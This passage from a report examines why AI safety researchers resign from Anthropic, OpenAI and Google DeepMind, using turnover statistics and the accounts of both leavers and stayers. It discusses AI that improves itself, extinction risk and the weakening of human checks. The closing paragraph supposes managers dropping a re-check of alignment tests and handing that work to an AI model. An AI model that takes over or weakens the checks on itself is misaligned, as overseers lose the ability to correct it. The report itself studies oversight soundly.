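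Shaya Zarkesh left at about the same time and explained why in an open letter to former colleagues dated November 26. He had worked on training Claude to use computers and then ran a team that maintained research infrastructure. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, he recalled that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all. Later it wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and then it went from accepting AI that improves itself to thinking it worth pursuing. He argued that if a company believes it is the most responsible developer, any safety measure that would make it lose its lead starts to look irresponsible. He cited the dropped promise to pause as an example of competitive pressure.

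Zarkesh credited Anthropic with real safety investments, including delaying its next pretraining run. He also admitted he had been too prejudiced against Altman, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. His account is better evidence about how Anthropic's strategy changed than about its safety tests, which were not his job.

### How many people leave anyway

AI researchers change jobs often, and rivals pay heavily to recruit them, so a safety team with no departures would be unusual. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that, in one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and John Jumper, known for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026.

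In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated normal turnover from public career profiles. It found that, across all kinds of staff, 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. These figures suggest that OpenAI loses about 18 percent of its staff in a typical year, so a team of 30 would lose about four people in eight months.

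The best-known count of safety staff comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 were left after departures that year. The loss of about fourteen people is more than three times the normal number. Kokotajlo, a critic, relied on his own knowledge of who did what and decided whom to include. Departures also come in clusters, because people follow a manager or friends to a new employer, so the people who left may not have each made a separate judgment about safety. Even so, his count would have to be far off for the number of departures to be normal. It covers one company for part of one year, and nobody seems to have published a similar count across the industry since then.

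Counting only the people who speak out could mislead in either direction. Suppose two companies each lose fifteen safety researchers in a year. At one, three leave over safety and all say so. At the other, nine leave over safety, but six keep quiet because they signed an agreement or need the company's permission to sell their shares. Outsiders see three protests at each. OpenAI's old exit agreements could have produced the second pattern before May 2024. Mills also notes that researchers who had resigned over safety before Coxon, particularly at Google, had worked for years and presumably had vested shares. People with less money may find it harder to leave, or to speak out when they do.

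Publicity has the opposite effect, because reporters prefer frightening resignations to dull ones. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, announced their exits within days of Coxon's. The headline of Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* presents them as raising the alarm together, but Engels had enjoyed his job. He had left three weeks before his announcement, so probably before Coxon's post, and had chosen METR over offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both men were very worried about AI, but neither is reported to have accused Google of ignoring a particular safety warning.

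Alex Turner's departure from the same laboratory shows more about internal checks. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, he resigned after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He said he had spent months urging stronger restrictions, and about 600 employees reportedly opposed the agreement. If his account is right, an expert objected to a specific decision and lost despite plenty of support. Leike's case has the same features. But Turner's dispute was about military use, and Google could reasonably reply that its business with governments is not for safety researchers to decide.

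### Those who stay

Staff who remain at the companies often agree with those who leave about the danger. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. (Scripps News reported his figure as under 10 percent.) He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and he thought it unclear whether the current work would produce one. He worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, a process he said was happening faster than the company had expected.

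This is more useful than Coxon's thread to anyone deciding whether to rely on AI safety judgment, because it comes from someone who works on the problem every day, reviewed one of Anthropic's safety cases and had an incentive to be more flattering. It also suggests that senior researchers at Anthropic can criticise their employer in public and keep their jobs, which an outsider could not learn from resignations.

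Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, and that many developers' staff desperately want to slow down. He stays because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He and Hubinger disagree with Coxon about whether a worried person does more good by staying. A researcher who leaves will tend to think the company can't be changed, and one who stays has to believe it can, so neither is a neutral judge. Zarkesh said he recognised only after leaving how far his judgment had been shaped by working among clever, well-meaning colleagues who shared the same biases.

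### What leaving changed

Kokotajlo's departure had the clearest effect, since his refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped end the threat to former employees' equity. Leike's departure may also have had an effect. OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee eleven days after he published his reasons for leaving, although the crisis of the previous November had already made a similar committee likely. OpenAI also restated its promise on computing power, in looser terms, after his team's complaint became public.

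The evidence that later resignations had an effect is weaker. Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier four days after Coxon's post and committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic is unlikely to have worked out such a commitment in four days, and the attack on Hugging Face and the employees' letter of July had already raised the pressure. Anthropic had also planned to delay its next pretraining run before Zarkesh wrote his letter. None of these departures is known to have stopped a training run or a release, or to have restored a human check that managers had dropped.

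People who leave safety teams may keep working on the problem. Engels plans to study at METR how misalignment arises in training and whether existing safeguards are adequate, and Paul Christiano now helps to oversee the company he left. But an outside researcher sees only what the company shows, and can't notice in an ordinary week that former colleagues have stopped reading a model's grades.

Members of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees could at least speak privately with every safety researcher who resigns, before the researcher's last day, and ask which results that person checked and who will check them now. Researchers who leave after Sharma could answer without publishing anything or breaking an agreement.

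In the test decision, a resignation could easily help the managers. Suppose the re-check takes six researchers three weeks, and two of them resign in protest at the plan to drop it. The other four would need four and a half weeks, unless the company hired replacements who can judge alignment tests. Dropping the re-check would then save the managers four and a half weeks instead of three, and the current model is available to take over the work on Monday.
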